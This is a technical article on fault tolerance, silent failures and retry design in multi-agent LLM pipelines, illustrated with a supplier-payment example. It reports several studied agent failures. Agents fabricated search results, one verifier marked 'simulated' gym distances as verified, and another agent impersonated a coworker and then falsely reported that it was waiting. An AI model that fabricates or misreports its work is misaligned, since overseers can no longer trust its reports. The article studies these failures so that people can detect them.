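# Fault tolerance and graceful degradation in orchestrated multi-agent LLM pipelines

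## What an orchestrated agent pipeline is and what it means to fail safely

An orchestrated agent pipeline is a software system in which one program or language model, the orchestrator, divides a task among several language-model agents and combines their results. Fault tolerance is the system's ability to keep delivering correct results when one of its parts fails. When that isn't possible, a system that degrades gracefully does less than usual, but what it still does is correct and its users learn what is missing. Engineers developed both ideas for ordinary computers and networks long before language models existed. Much of that work transfers to agents, but some doesn't, mainly because a language model can fail without crashing and return a wrong result that looks fine.

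### One invoice, four subagents

A language model on its own only generates text from text. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act, step by step. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this process as a loop. In each turn, the program collects an observation, retrieves any relevant stored memory, has the model propose an action, validates the proposal and executes it. The result feeds into the next turn. The action is often a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and gives its arguments. The model only writes the call and has no direct access to systems such as databases. The surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, checks that the arguments have the right form and runs the function.

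Suppose a company uses an orchestrated agent pipeline to pay its suppliers. A PDF invoice arrives for 200 valves at €62 each, €12,400 in total. The orchestrator gives the file to a subagent that only reads invoices, which returns a short record of the supplier, invoice number, quantity, unit price and total. The orchestrator passes this record to a second subagent, which searches the company's contracts, compares the terms and replies that the invoice matches. The orchestrator then tells a third subagent to pay. That subagent issues a tool call to the bank with an account, an amount and a reference, and the bank returns a transaction number. A fourth subagent receives the results of the other three and writes a report for the accounts staff.

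Each of these transfers is a handoff, and a subagent works with what the handoff contains plus whatever its own tools can fetch. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a developer guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes the same arrangement in the company's coding product, where the main agent writes code and sends subagents to search large codebases. Each subagent has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and returns only distilled findings, which keeps the orchestrator's context free for the main task. But the guide warns that after several handoffs "critical details are often lost or summarized away", and it advises starting with the simplest arrangement that could work. In the payment pipeline, the third subagent never sees the invoice, so it can't check whether the number it receives came from the wrong line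 of the PDF.

The orchestrator can be a language model that plans as it goes or an ordinary program that runs the four steps in a fixed order. In both cases, the whole pipeline stops if the orchestrator fails.

### Faults, failures and silence

The usual vocabulary for describing system failures grew out of work that a committee of computer scientists began in 1980. The 2004 version, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which people treat as the same thing in everyday speech. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error.

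Suppose the company and its supplier signed an amendment in the spring that cut the price by 5%, but nobody added it to the index that the search tool uses. The gap in the index is the fault. The second subagent finds the original contract and treats €62 as the current price, which is the error. When it replies that the invoice matches, that subagent has failed, but the pipeline has not, because the money is still in the account. The pipeline fails when the payment subagent pays €12,400 instead of the €11,780 the company owed. The second subagent's failure acted as a fault in the payment subagent. The spread of a single error through later steps that rely on it is called a cascade.

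Nothing in this story raised an alarm. The search returned a genuine contract, the comparison was arithmetically right, and the bank accepted a valid order. A silent failure is a wrong or incomplete result that raises no error and looks valid to whatever receives it. Avižienis and colleagues use the term differently, for a component that delivers no output at all, and would call the valve payment an unsignaled failure. Researchers who study agents tend to use "silent" in the newer sense. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, for example, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply it to failures that give no immediate signal. Missing output is easier to catch because a timer can detect it.

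### Four ways a run can end

Twelve invoices are due today, and the contract behind one of them will not load. The run can end in four ways.

| Outcome | What happens to the invoices | What the accounts department reads |
|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | A second attempt loads the contract, and the pipeline pays all twelve correctly | Twelve checked and paid |
| Declared reduced service | The pipeline pays eleven and holds the twelfth | Eleven checked and paid; one unchecked and unpaid, with the reason |
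| Safe stop | The pipeline halts before the next payment and keeps a record of what it has already paid | Run halted, at which point, and what it needs to continue |
| Confident wrong result | A subagent fills the gap with a plausible price, and the pipeline pays all twelve | Twelve checked and paid |

The first and last reports are identical, so anyone who counts completed runs will score them the same and score the two in between lower.

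In a pipeline that moves money, graceful degradation has to mean declared reduced service, which is stricter than some common definitions. Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* allows a system under heavy load to continue "possibly with reduced performance or accuracy". That is sensible for a search engine, where a slightly worse ranking does little harm, but a less accurate payment is simply wrong. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* is closer to the stricter definition. It treats choosing which requirement to give up, when a system cannot meet them all, as a business decision, and suggests that payment processing might put consistency first where a real-time application would put availability first. Its advice on batches, which fits the twelve invoices well, is to continue when one operation fails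 and return which ones succeeded, which failed and why.

A pipeline stops safely when it halts in a state from which nothing harmful follows and the work can resume. If the pipeline halts just after the third subagent has sent its order and just before the bank's answer arrives, the money may or may not have moved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a missing response is no evidence that an action failed, because the response can get lost after the action has gone through. If the payment did go through and the restarted pipeline sends the order again, it pays the supplier twice. The stop is therefore safe only if the pipeline recorded the order before sending it and a person or program checks with the bank before trying again. The 2004 taxonomy calls a system fail-stop if it fails, to an acceptable extent, only by halting, and fail-safe if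 its failures have only minor consequences, so a payment pipeline can be fail-stop without being fail-safe.

### How small error rates add up

When every step depends on the ones before it, modest error rates compound. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $s$, the whole succeeds with probability

$$s^n.$$

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all ten steps succeed is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. For four steps it would be 81%, but a pipeline with four subagents usually has more than four steps, since each subagent may make several tool calls. Wang and colleagues calculate that even at 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps.

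Checking improves the odds. Let $d$ be the share of errors that some check detects, and $r$ the share of detected errors that the pipeline then repairs before moving on. A step now ends well if it was right the first time, or if it was wrong and the pipeline both caught and fixed it:

$$s' = s + (1-s)\,d\,r.$$

With $d = 0.8$ and $r = 0.9$, a step's success rate rises from 95% to 98.6%, and a pipeline of ten such steps succeeds about 87% of the time.

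The remaining 13% mixes two of the outcomes in the table. At each step, 1% of the work contains an undetected error, and 0.4% contains an error that a check detected but the pipeline could not repair. A well-built pipeline can stop on the second kind. Over ten steps, the first leftover error is undetected in about 9% of runs and detected in about 4%. At these values, better detection helps more than better repair. Perfect repair with the same detection would raise the total to 90%. Perfect detection with the same repair would raise it to 95%, and the pipeline could then stop safely on every remaining failure.

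All of this rests on assumptions that real agents violate. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) formally states the two assumptions behind $s^n$, that steps fail independently and that the final answer is correct if and only if every step is. The second assumption rules out self-correction, where a later step fixes an earlier mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) notes that models may correct their mistakes and that their accuracy per step does not stay constant over a long task.

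Measured success rates fall both above and below the formula's predictions. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of increasing length. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks, so the formula predicts about 33% on tasks roughly four times as long. It solved 22.2%, which fits the idea that an agent with a wrong hypothesis tends to stick with it. But the average over all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the same rough calculation gives 34%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful null model rather than an empirically confirmed law, which seems right. The formula helps explain why ten decent steps can make a poor pipeline, but it is not good for forecasting how a particular pipeline will perform.

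Wang and colleagues use a slightly richer model in which repair need not be immediate. A run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. If each step has a 3% chance of contaminating a clean run and a 5% chance of making existing contamination irreversible, only about one run in ten survives a hundred steps without any recovery. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten survive. The parameters are illustrative, but late detection is clearly worth having, provided it comes before an irreversible action such as sending a payment.

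We can't assume that $d = 0.8$ is typical either. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, there was evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. This figure doesn't estimate $d$, because a sample of only failed runs leaves out those in which an agent caught the mistake. It does suggest that agents often had evidence from which they could have detected the error.

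The formula for $s'$ also ignores false alarms, in which a check rejects good work. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on multi-step tasks and found that they reported a problem in 26.8% of the cases where the tool call had succeeded. In the payment pipeline, each false alarm could hold up an invoice for no reason.

### What carries over from ordinary distributed systems

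A distributed system is a set of computers that work on a common job by exchanging messages. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties that teams of agents share with such systems: each member sees only local information, members coordinate through messages, several work at the same time, and any of them can fail. Teams of agents therefore have many of the same problems, such as one slow member holding up the rest or two members overwriting each other's work. Many of the same remedies also apply. Time limits, saved state and redundant copies are all useful in the payment pipeline, and they handle a dropped bank connection much as they would in any other distributed system.

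The analogy weakens where, as Mieczkowski and colleagues put it, failures become "semantic and probabilistic".

Conventional networks use checksums to detect damaged data and retransmission to replace lost data. These protect the delivery of a message, but they don't catch semantic failures, where the message arrives intact and its content is false or incomplete, like the second subagent's reply about the valves. Zhou and colleagues show a message that has lost some of its evidence fields but remains syntactically valid and passes a verifier without any warning. Agents don't reliably catch such errors either. Kraishan broke tools in the middle of a task and recorded whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error message, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value in the expected format. The baseline for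 comparison is 26.8%, the rate at which agents reported a problem when nothing was wrong.

A language model is probabilistic, so the same input can produce different outputs, whereas an ordinary program normally does the same thing again. The model usually picks each next word with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. Setting it to zero doesn't fully remove the variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab: servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can slightly change the arithmetic behind an answer.

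Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured the effect at the usual temperature by running six models from the 2024–25 generation ten times each on 19 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between runs was 0.87 for the order of tool calls and 0.69 for their arguments. The differences in arguments did not predict failure in that benchmark, and many were only in capitalisation or phrasing. Such differences matter more for payments, because banks and other services commonly recognise a repeated request by a key or reference that stays the same. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent's model writes the request afresh on each attempt, so a key derived from the first version may not match the second. If the reference is "Invoice 2231" on one attempt and "INV-2231 valves" on the next, the bank may process two payments.

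Variation can also help, since a second attempt may succeed where a conventional program would hit the same bug again, but it makes experiments harder to interpret. When Kraishan ran the same model on the same task twice with no fault, the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Against that baseline, losing a tool reduced how often agents reached the expected end state to 39.9%, while timeouts, renamed parameters and corrupted values produced no clear drop. All four faults would have looked harmful if the comparison had been with a single clean run.

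## How subagents fail and how far an error travels

An orchestrator can detect a subagent's failure only from what the subagent returns and when, because it can't observe what happens inside. Judged by those signals, a subagent can fail in seven ways.

| What comes back | Example in the payment pipeline | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | The contract search never returns | A timer |
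| A late answer | The contract check arrives after the orchestrator has given up and started another | A timer |
| An explicit error | The bank refuses the order because too many requests came in that minute | The error message |
| A malformed answer | The invoice record has no total | A format check |
| A plausible false answer | "Matches the contract", based on the price before the amendment | The amendment itself |
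| A false report of completion | "Paid", although no order reached the bank | The bank's own records |
| Work on the wrong task | The subagent confirms that a contract exists, when the orchestrator needed a price comparison | The original request |

Timers and format checks add almost no overhead. But false answers, false reports of completion and work on the wrong task are silent failures, and catching them requires a second source of information.

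These quiet failures seem to be more common than crashes. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing tool for multi-agent software. The tool exposed 61 failures in 16 open-source applications, and only five of those failures crashed the program. Three conventional testing tools, which look for crashes, each found between two and six failures. The applications were small (80 to 550 lines of code) and language models decided what counted as a failure, so the proportion of crashes is only a rough guide. But it fits the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, of which 72 ended with a wrong output and 23 with no answer to the task.

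### The seven failures in practice

A missing answer can come from a simple configuration mistake. One of the applications that Hui and colleagues tested makes short videos, and its last agent has to produce the video and then announce that the work is finished. The configuration didn't allow any agent to speak twice in a row, so the agent never made the announcement and the program looped.

An agent can also keep responding while it waits for something that will never arrive. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different coworker, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A timer that only checks whether an agent is still responding would not have detected this failure.

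The effects of late answers are hard to study. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed a single model call by one second and measured how much longer the whole run took. In a two-agent demonstration, the run took about one second longer. In ChatDev, where agents design, write and test software together, the mean increase was 48.1 seconds and the median was 13.9 seconds. When they delayed a handoff instead, the mean increase was 59.2 seconds and the median was 6.6 seconds.

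The large numbers may not mean much, because ChatDev runs vary in length anyway, and even ordinary variation looks very large next to a one-second delay.

The wide gap between mean and median suggests that a few very long runs account for most of the slowdown. Comparing two sets of fault-free runs would show how much of the slowdown the delay caused.

Explicit errors are the easiest to handle because the message often indicates what to do next. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) sorts tool faults by whether a retry can succeed, as it can after a brief timeout or a temporary rate limit but not after the provider has suspended the account. But the message only helps if it reaches something that can act on it. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In 26 of them, the model provider's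 content filter had blocked one of the orchestrator's own requests and ended the run. In 25 of those, the surrounding script then turned the error into a plausible but false final answer that no agent had produced. The people who had labelled these runs earlier blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25.

Software that is too lenient about format can turn a malformed answer into a wrong one. If a subagent that reads invoices returns "12.400", meaning 12,400 euros, a strict format check will reject it, but a lenient one may read it as 12 euros and 40 cents.

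Plausible false answers have several causes. Wang and colleagues traced 42% of their failed runs to an agent that made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or the result of a search it never ran, and in 11% it misread or dropped something in its input. Some fabrications led to false reports of completion. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Deliberate deception could produce such a report, but so could an agent with no intent to deceive.

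Subagents often work on the wrong task because the orchestrator gave it to them. Wang and colleagues also studied 59 failed runs of CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of specialised agents. In 20% of them, the fault arose before the team started work, mostly because the manager had passed on a garbled or substituted task. Subagents can also depart from correct instructions. In tests by Hui and colleagues, one agent was told to analyse property listings in Rome but analysed listings in Milan. Comparing the result with the subagent's instructions would catch the Milan mistake but miss a garbled task, because the instructions themselves would be wrong.

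### The MAST catalogue

The best-known catalogue of these failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025 in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Expert annotators read about 150 traces (complete logs of what the agents wrote and did) and built the categories from what they found. They counted a run as failed if the system did not achieve the task's objectives. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

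The researchers used a language model, OpenAI's o1, to label more traces. The full collection has 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems, so the high agreement between human labelers covers a small sample, and the published shares depend mostly on the model's labels.

The shares also changed between versions of the paper. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes the earlier shares, which come from just over 200 traces.

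| Group | Failure modes | Earlier share | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning | 36.9% | 32.3% |
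| Task verification | Stopping too early; missing or incomplete verification; incorrect verification | 21.3% | 23.5% |

In the latest version, the most common failure mode is repeating steps, which accounts for 15.7% of all the failures that the annotators or the model labelled. One run can have several failures.

These percentages come from systems and models that are now old. Many of the traces are from GPT-4o and models of its generation, running in frameworks from 2024 and early 2025. The percentages also depend on which systems and tasks the researchers chose, so they aren't estimates of how often each failure happens in real use.

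### What later studies confirmed and changed

Incorrect verification, in which an agent approves something wrong, still matters in newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents running on three of them and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. No other failure mode separated failed runs from successful ones as clearly in any of the three models. But a mode that appears in half of successful runs is a poor sign of failure on its own. *MASIF* (2026) addresses this problem by studying errors that don't decide the outcome, in both successful and failed runs.

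The mix of failures has changed more. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), where an agent can consult a stronger model, the most common failures were incorrect verification and ignoring another agent's input. Ignored input made up only 1.9% of the failures in MAST. Part of the difference must come from the design, since agents can't ignore advice they never receive. Agents also ignored input much more often when fixing software bugs than in simulated customer service.

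*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries* (2026) argues that three of MAST's failure modes (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations) don't arise when each agent has its own context. If so, a pipeline like the payment one would avoid repeated steps, MAST's most common mode. I doubt it would avoid them entirely, since a subagent with a private context can still make the same tool call over and over.

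Tool faults like those in ReliabilityBench, by contrast, are largely missing from MAST. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) collected 1,196 failures from public discussions and code changes on GitHub, and 63% of them were of types with no counterpart in MAST. Failures of external tools and services were the largest group. The GitHub data ends in mid-2025, so it is about as old as MAST's. The share of tool failures is probably inflated, because developers are more likely to report an error message than a wrong answer that nobody noticed.

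MAST is also limited because its labels describe symptoms rather than causes. Wang and colleagues labelled 44 of their runs "incorrect verification" and then looked for the origin of each error. Sixteen began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, six with a corrupted handoff, four with a misread observation and two with a defective brief. These causes need different remedies. Tracing a claim to its source would expose a fabrication, but a corrupted handoff is only visible when checked against the user's original request. A language model did the labelling here too, and *MAESTRO* (2026) found that models given the same definitions and outputs can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure.

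### Where errors start and where they surface

Errors tend to occur well before they cause a visible failure. In runs from the larger of the two collections that Wang and colleagues used, the median error entered 18% of the way through, and the visible failure typically followed after another two thirds of the run. Misread observations travelled a median of 8.5 steps, compared with 5 for fabrications.

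An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the orchestrator's new plan changed the next action but kept the false assumption behind it, so the same problem came back in another form. To learn how often agents do remove an error, researchers have to plant errors and track what happens.

### Five planted failures in a chain

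*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied failures planted in a chain of arithmetic steps, each of which uses the result of the one before. Because the steps are arithmetic, the researchers could check every stage against the correct value. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work through the chain and planted one of five failures by changing the prompt, with 30 runs for each. They then repeated the experiment with the same calculation presented as a loan approval, with stages for roles such as a risk analyst and a compliance officer.

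| Planted failure | Correct final result, arithmetic | Later stages corrupted, arithmetic | Correct final result, loan approval | Later stages corrupted, loan approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error | 100% | 0 | 70% | 0.6 |
| Ambiguous delegation | 30% | 1.4 | 40% | 1.2 |
| Polluted context | 0% | 2.0 | 0% | 2.0 |
| Conflicting outputs | 0% | 2.0 | 0% | 2.0 |
| Premature action | 0% | 2.0 | 0% | 2.0 |

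Claude recovered from every tool error in the arithmetic version because it could do the sums without the tool. A payment subagent has no such substitute when the bank's interface is down. When the delegation was ambiguous about which operation to perform, Claude guessed correctly about a third of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 13% to 47%, so the rise to 40% in the loan version may be due to chance.

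Claude Sonnet never recovered from polluted context, conflicting outputs or premature action. Automatic retries didn't help, because the planted failure was still in the prompt on the next attempt. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never recovered from these three failures either, and Claude Opus 4.8 recovered only from 10% of the conflicting outputs. In the same comparison, Opus recovered from 10% of ambiguous delegations and Sonnet from 33%.

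The researchers then varied the length of the chain and counted how many later stages each error corrupted. Tool errors corrupted none at any length. The averages for the other four failures combined were as follows.

| Stages in the chain | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later stages corrupted, on average | 0.93 | 1.85 | 2.80 | 3.63 | 4.67 |

Chen and colleagues call this growth partly structural. Each stage takes its input from the stage before, so an uncorrected wrong number makes everything after it wrong too. In a chain of seven stages, five come after the planted error, and the three kinds of failure that Claude never recovered from corrupted all five every time. Only ambiguous delegation varied, corrupting an average of 3.7 stages. The overall figure is the average of 5, 5, 5 and 3.7. A longer chain gives an error more stages to corrupt, but the experiment doesn't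 show that an error is more likely to pass from one stage to the next in a longer chain.

The conclusion is further limited because the failures were planted in prompts and a single Claude agent worked through every stage, with no separate subagents or real handoffs. Real subagents may have their own tools and evidence for spotting a mistake, but they may also lose details in a handoff that a single agent would have kept. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

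The chain also contained very little that could expose a wrong number. In a follow-up test, the researchers gave the model the correct value from the previous stage and permission to fix anomalies, and it recovered from 67% of the failures other than tool errors. With permission alone, it recovered from 8%, no better than the ordinary set-up, so the improvement came from having a reliable value to compare with. In the payment pipeline, a checker could catch a misread total by multiplying 200 valves by €62, but it would need the amendment to catch the outdated price.

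*OrchestraBench* also includes a small test of routing errors. A router chose one of four ways to handle each of 26 tasks, ten of which had missing or misleading labels. A rule based on keywords and labels misrouted all ten, while Claude and a simple text-matching program that read the task descriptions routed them all correctly.

### A model of how an error spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, borrow from the mathematics of epidemics to describe how one false claim spreads among $n$ agents that exchange messages in rounds. Their model uses these symbols:

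- $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ relies on the false claim in round $t$. The average over all agents, $S(t)$, is the claim's coverage.
- $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ reads what agent $j$ writes, and 0 otherwise. The table of all these values is the matrix $A$.
- $\beta$ is the probability that reading one message containing the claim leads an agent to adopt it.
- $\delta$ is the probability that an agent drops the claim again in a given round, through correction or forgetting.

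From one round to the next, the probability changes according to

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta\,a_{ij}\,s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first term covers agents that already rely on the claim and keep it. The second covers agents that don't yet rely on it and adopt it from at least one message they read. The product is the probability that they adopt it from none of those messages, assuming each message has an independent effect.

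While the claim is still rare, the rule simplifies to

$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \bigl((1-\delta)I + \beta A\bigr)\,\mathbf{s}(t),$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ lists the probabilities for all agents and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves them unchanged. The long-run growth of this system depends on the spectral radius $\rho(A)$, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $A$. Roughly, it measures how strongly the network multiplies a signal that keeps circulating. The claim's reach changes by a factor of about $1-\delta+\beta\rho(A)$ per round, so it grows when

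$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta.$$

In a star of five agents, a hub exchanges messages with four others that don't talk to each other. The hub starts with a value of 2 and the others with 1 each. If every agent replaces its value with the sum of the values it reads, the hub gets 4 and the others get 2. Every value has doubled, so $\rho(A) = 2$. In a fully connected group of five, every agent reads four others, so $\rho(A) = 4$.

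Suppose the same agents, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.3$, are arranged in either the star or the fully connected group. In the star, $\beta\rho(A)$ is 0.2, which is less than $\delta$, so the claim shrinks by about 10% per round. In the fully connected group, it is 0.4, which is greater than $\delta$, so the claim grows by about 10% per round.

The two arrangements differ less under the values that Xie and colleagues fitted to real agents. For the star they found $\beta = 0.67$ and $\delta = 0$, and for the fully connected group $\beta = 0.37$ and $\delta = 0.025$. The resulting values of $\beta\rho(A)$ are 1.34 and 1.48, both far above $\delta$. The lower $\beta$ in the connected group offsets most of the effect of its extra links, perhaps because an agent that reads four messages gives each one less weight. If so, $\beta$ isn't a fixed property of the agents, and a value measured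 in one arrangement can't be used to predict what happens in another.

A more basic limit of the growth condition is that it can never hold in a one-way chain, whatever the value of $\beta$. Each agent reads only the one before it, so nothing circulates and $\rho(A) = 0$. Yet coverage reached 92% in the experiment with a five-agent chain. The spectral radius describes growth over many rounds, but a chain ends after its last agent, and an error can reach that agent without any long-run growth. For a pipeline that passes work forward once, a result below the threshold therefore does not indicate safety.

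The fitted values come from a test in which Xie and colleagues planted a meaningless codeword and counted an agent as affected if its output contained the exact string. Agents had no reason to reject the codeword, so a $\delta$ close to zero is not surprising. The experiment measured how readily agents copy text, which may differ from how readily they accept a false claim.

A second experiment used a more realistic error, an outdated notice that a data source had moved. The researchers put it into the instructions of one agent in each of six common frameworks. By the end, every agent had adopted it in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% had in the sixth. Some of these teams included reviewers, but they didn't reliably stop the error. However, agents normally treat their instructions as authoritative. When the researchers inserted a false claim into an ordinary message without trying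 to make it more convincing, it rarely reached the final result in most settings.

How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two star-shaped systems, an error at the hub reached every agent, while an error that started with a worker reached 9.7% of agents in one system and 15.9% in the other. The hub can evidently filter out a worker's mistake, but no agent is positioned to do the same for the hub's.

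An error moves through the payment pipeline as it would along a chain because each subagent runs only once, even though the pipeline is laid out as a star, with every handoff going through the orchestrator. To cause a wrong payment, the outdated valve price has to be passed on twice, from the contract checker to the orchestrator and from the orchestrator to the payment subagent. If each handoff passed it on with a probability of 0.92, the value fitted for the chain, the wrong payment would go out about 85% of the time.

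## Retries, time limits and substitutes

When a call to a tool or model visibly fails, the pipeline can retry it, use a substitute, change its plan or give up. The right choice depends mainly on how long the fault will last. A transient fault, such as a dropped connection, clears on its own, and an intermittent one comes and goes. A permanent fault lasts until someone fixes it, so retrying only wastes time. Retries do little against silent failures. No error triggers a retry and, as Chen and colleagues found, retrying can't fix a mistake that is still in the prompt.

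### The decision after a failed call

The pseudocode below handles one request. It belongs in the harness, because ordinary code can enforce limits that a language model might ignore.

```
for attempt = 1 to 3:
    if the circuit breaker is open: leave the loop
    send the request, with a time limit
    if a valid answer arrives: return it
    record the failure in the circuit breaker

    if the request may have taken effect and repeating it is not safe:
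        stop and find out what happened
    if the fault looks permanent: leave the loop
    if this was attempt 3, or the retry budget or deadline has run out:
        leave the loop
    wait 2^(attempt - 1) seconds, plus a random extra

if an equivalent tool or model works: return its answer
else if another plan avoids this call: replan
else: give up and report what is missing
```

The safety check comes first because it rules out substitutes as well as retries. If a bank never answered a payment order, sending the order through a second bank is as risky as sending it to the first again.

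The harness can begin to tell transient faults from permanent ones by checking the status code that a web service returns. Google Cloud's *Retry strategy*, a guide to calling the company's language models, recommends retrying after a timeout (code 408), a rate limit (429) or a server error (500 and above). The other codes in the 400s point to a mistake in the request, such as an invalid key, that a retry would repeat.

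These codes give only a first guess at whether an error is temporary. A 429 often means a brief spike in traffic, but it can also mean that a customer has used up the fixed capacity they bought. An error that looks permanent can also clear up as new data spreads between servers, according to the Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*. For example, a contract uploaded a moment ago might be missing from the first search but appear in the second.

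Repeating a request is safe if the action is idempotent, meaning that doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Looking up a contract is idempotent, but paying an invoice isn't unless the bank recognises the duplicate. Generating text with a model is borderline because the second answer may differ from the first, but Google Cloud considers a retry generally safe because the request changes nothing on the server. That reasoning doesn't apply to retrying a whole subagent, which may have sent an email or placed an order before it failed.

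### Time limits

Amazon's engineers usually set a time limit by choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%. If 99.9% of contract searches finish within four seconds, the limit is four seconds. With a much shorter limit, the pipeline would abandon and repeat searches that were about to succeed, and the extra requests could slow the service further.

A time limit that is too long can do even more damage. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives an example of servers that can process 1,000 requests at once and normally take a tenth of a second for each. A thousand requests arrive every second, and 5% of them start to hang. With a limit of 100 seconds, the hanging requests alone would occupy 5,000 slots. This leaves too little capacity for the healthy requests, and about 80% of all requests fail.

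It is harder to set a time limit for a subagent than for a database search because run times vary a lot even without a fault, as they do in ChatDev. A single limit for a whole subagent will cut off some good runs or leave the orchestrator waiting far too long for a bad one. It is more practical to set tight limits on individual tool calls and one deadline for the whole task, which each caller passes on. In Google's example, the first server has 30 seconds, uses seven and gives the next server the remaining 23. Without a shared deadline, a search can keep running long after the orchestrator has stopped waiting for the subagent that requested it.

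### What three attempts achieve

If each attempt fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $k$ attempts in a row all fail with probability $p^k$. When 20% of calls fail, three attempts reduce the failure rate to

$$0.2^3 = 0.008,$$

or 0.8%. The cost is small, since the average request needs only $1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24$ calls. With a permanent fault, $p$ is 1. All three attempts fail, and the service receives three times as many calls as it would without retries.

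Attempts are only independent if the fault has a chance to clear between them. Exponential backoff allows time for this by doubling the wait after each failure. Google Cloud's Python library makes up to five attempts by default, with waits of roughly one, two, four and eight seconds between them. That total of about 15 seconds is enough for a brief network problem to clear, but not for most outages. On 4 December 2026, OpenAI's *Elevated error rates in the Agents API* (2026) reported a fault in the company's interface for running agents, and 14 minutes later OpenAI had still not reported a cause or a fix. A pipeline with these default settings would have run out of attempts long before then, although some retries may succeed when only some requests are failing.

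The random extra wait in the pseudocode, called jitter, matters when many callers fail at once. If an orchestrator starts twelve subagents together and they all hit the same rate limit, identical waits will make them all retry at the same time. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) recommends jitter to spread these retries out.

### How retries overload a service

Retries multiply when several layers of a system each retry. Suppose the orchestrator tries the contract check three times, the subagent tries its search three times per check, and the underlying software library sends each search request up to three times. One invoice can then cause $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ requests to the contract database. According to the Amazon Builders' Library, five layers increase the load 243-fold. Google gives a figure of 64 for three layers because it counts three retries as four attempts.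 Anyone who configures a retry limit should check whether it includes the first try.

Even retries at a single layer can turn a slight overload into a serious one. In another of Google's examples, a server that can handle 10,000 requests per second receives 10,100. It rejects 100 of them, and a second later the callers send those again on top of the next 10,100. Now 200 fail, then 300, and eventually the server may crash. If rejecting a request takes the server a lot of work, retries can keep it overloaded even after new traffic drops to 9,000 per second.

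For low-cost operations, Amazon's engineers prefer to retry at only one layer. AWS suggests a limit of zero or one retry for services lower in the stack, which leaves most retries to the layers above. That advice fits agent pipelines less well because model calls are expensive. If the orchestrator restarts a whole subagent after its last search timed out, the operator pays again for every model call the subagent had already made. Retrying at a layer close to the failed search is cheaper, as long as the outer layers don't then retry the same fault.

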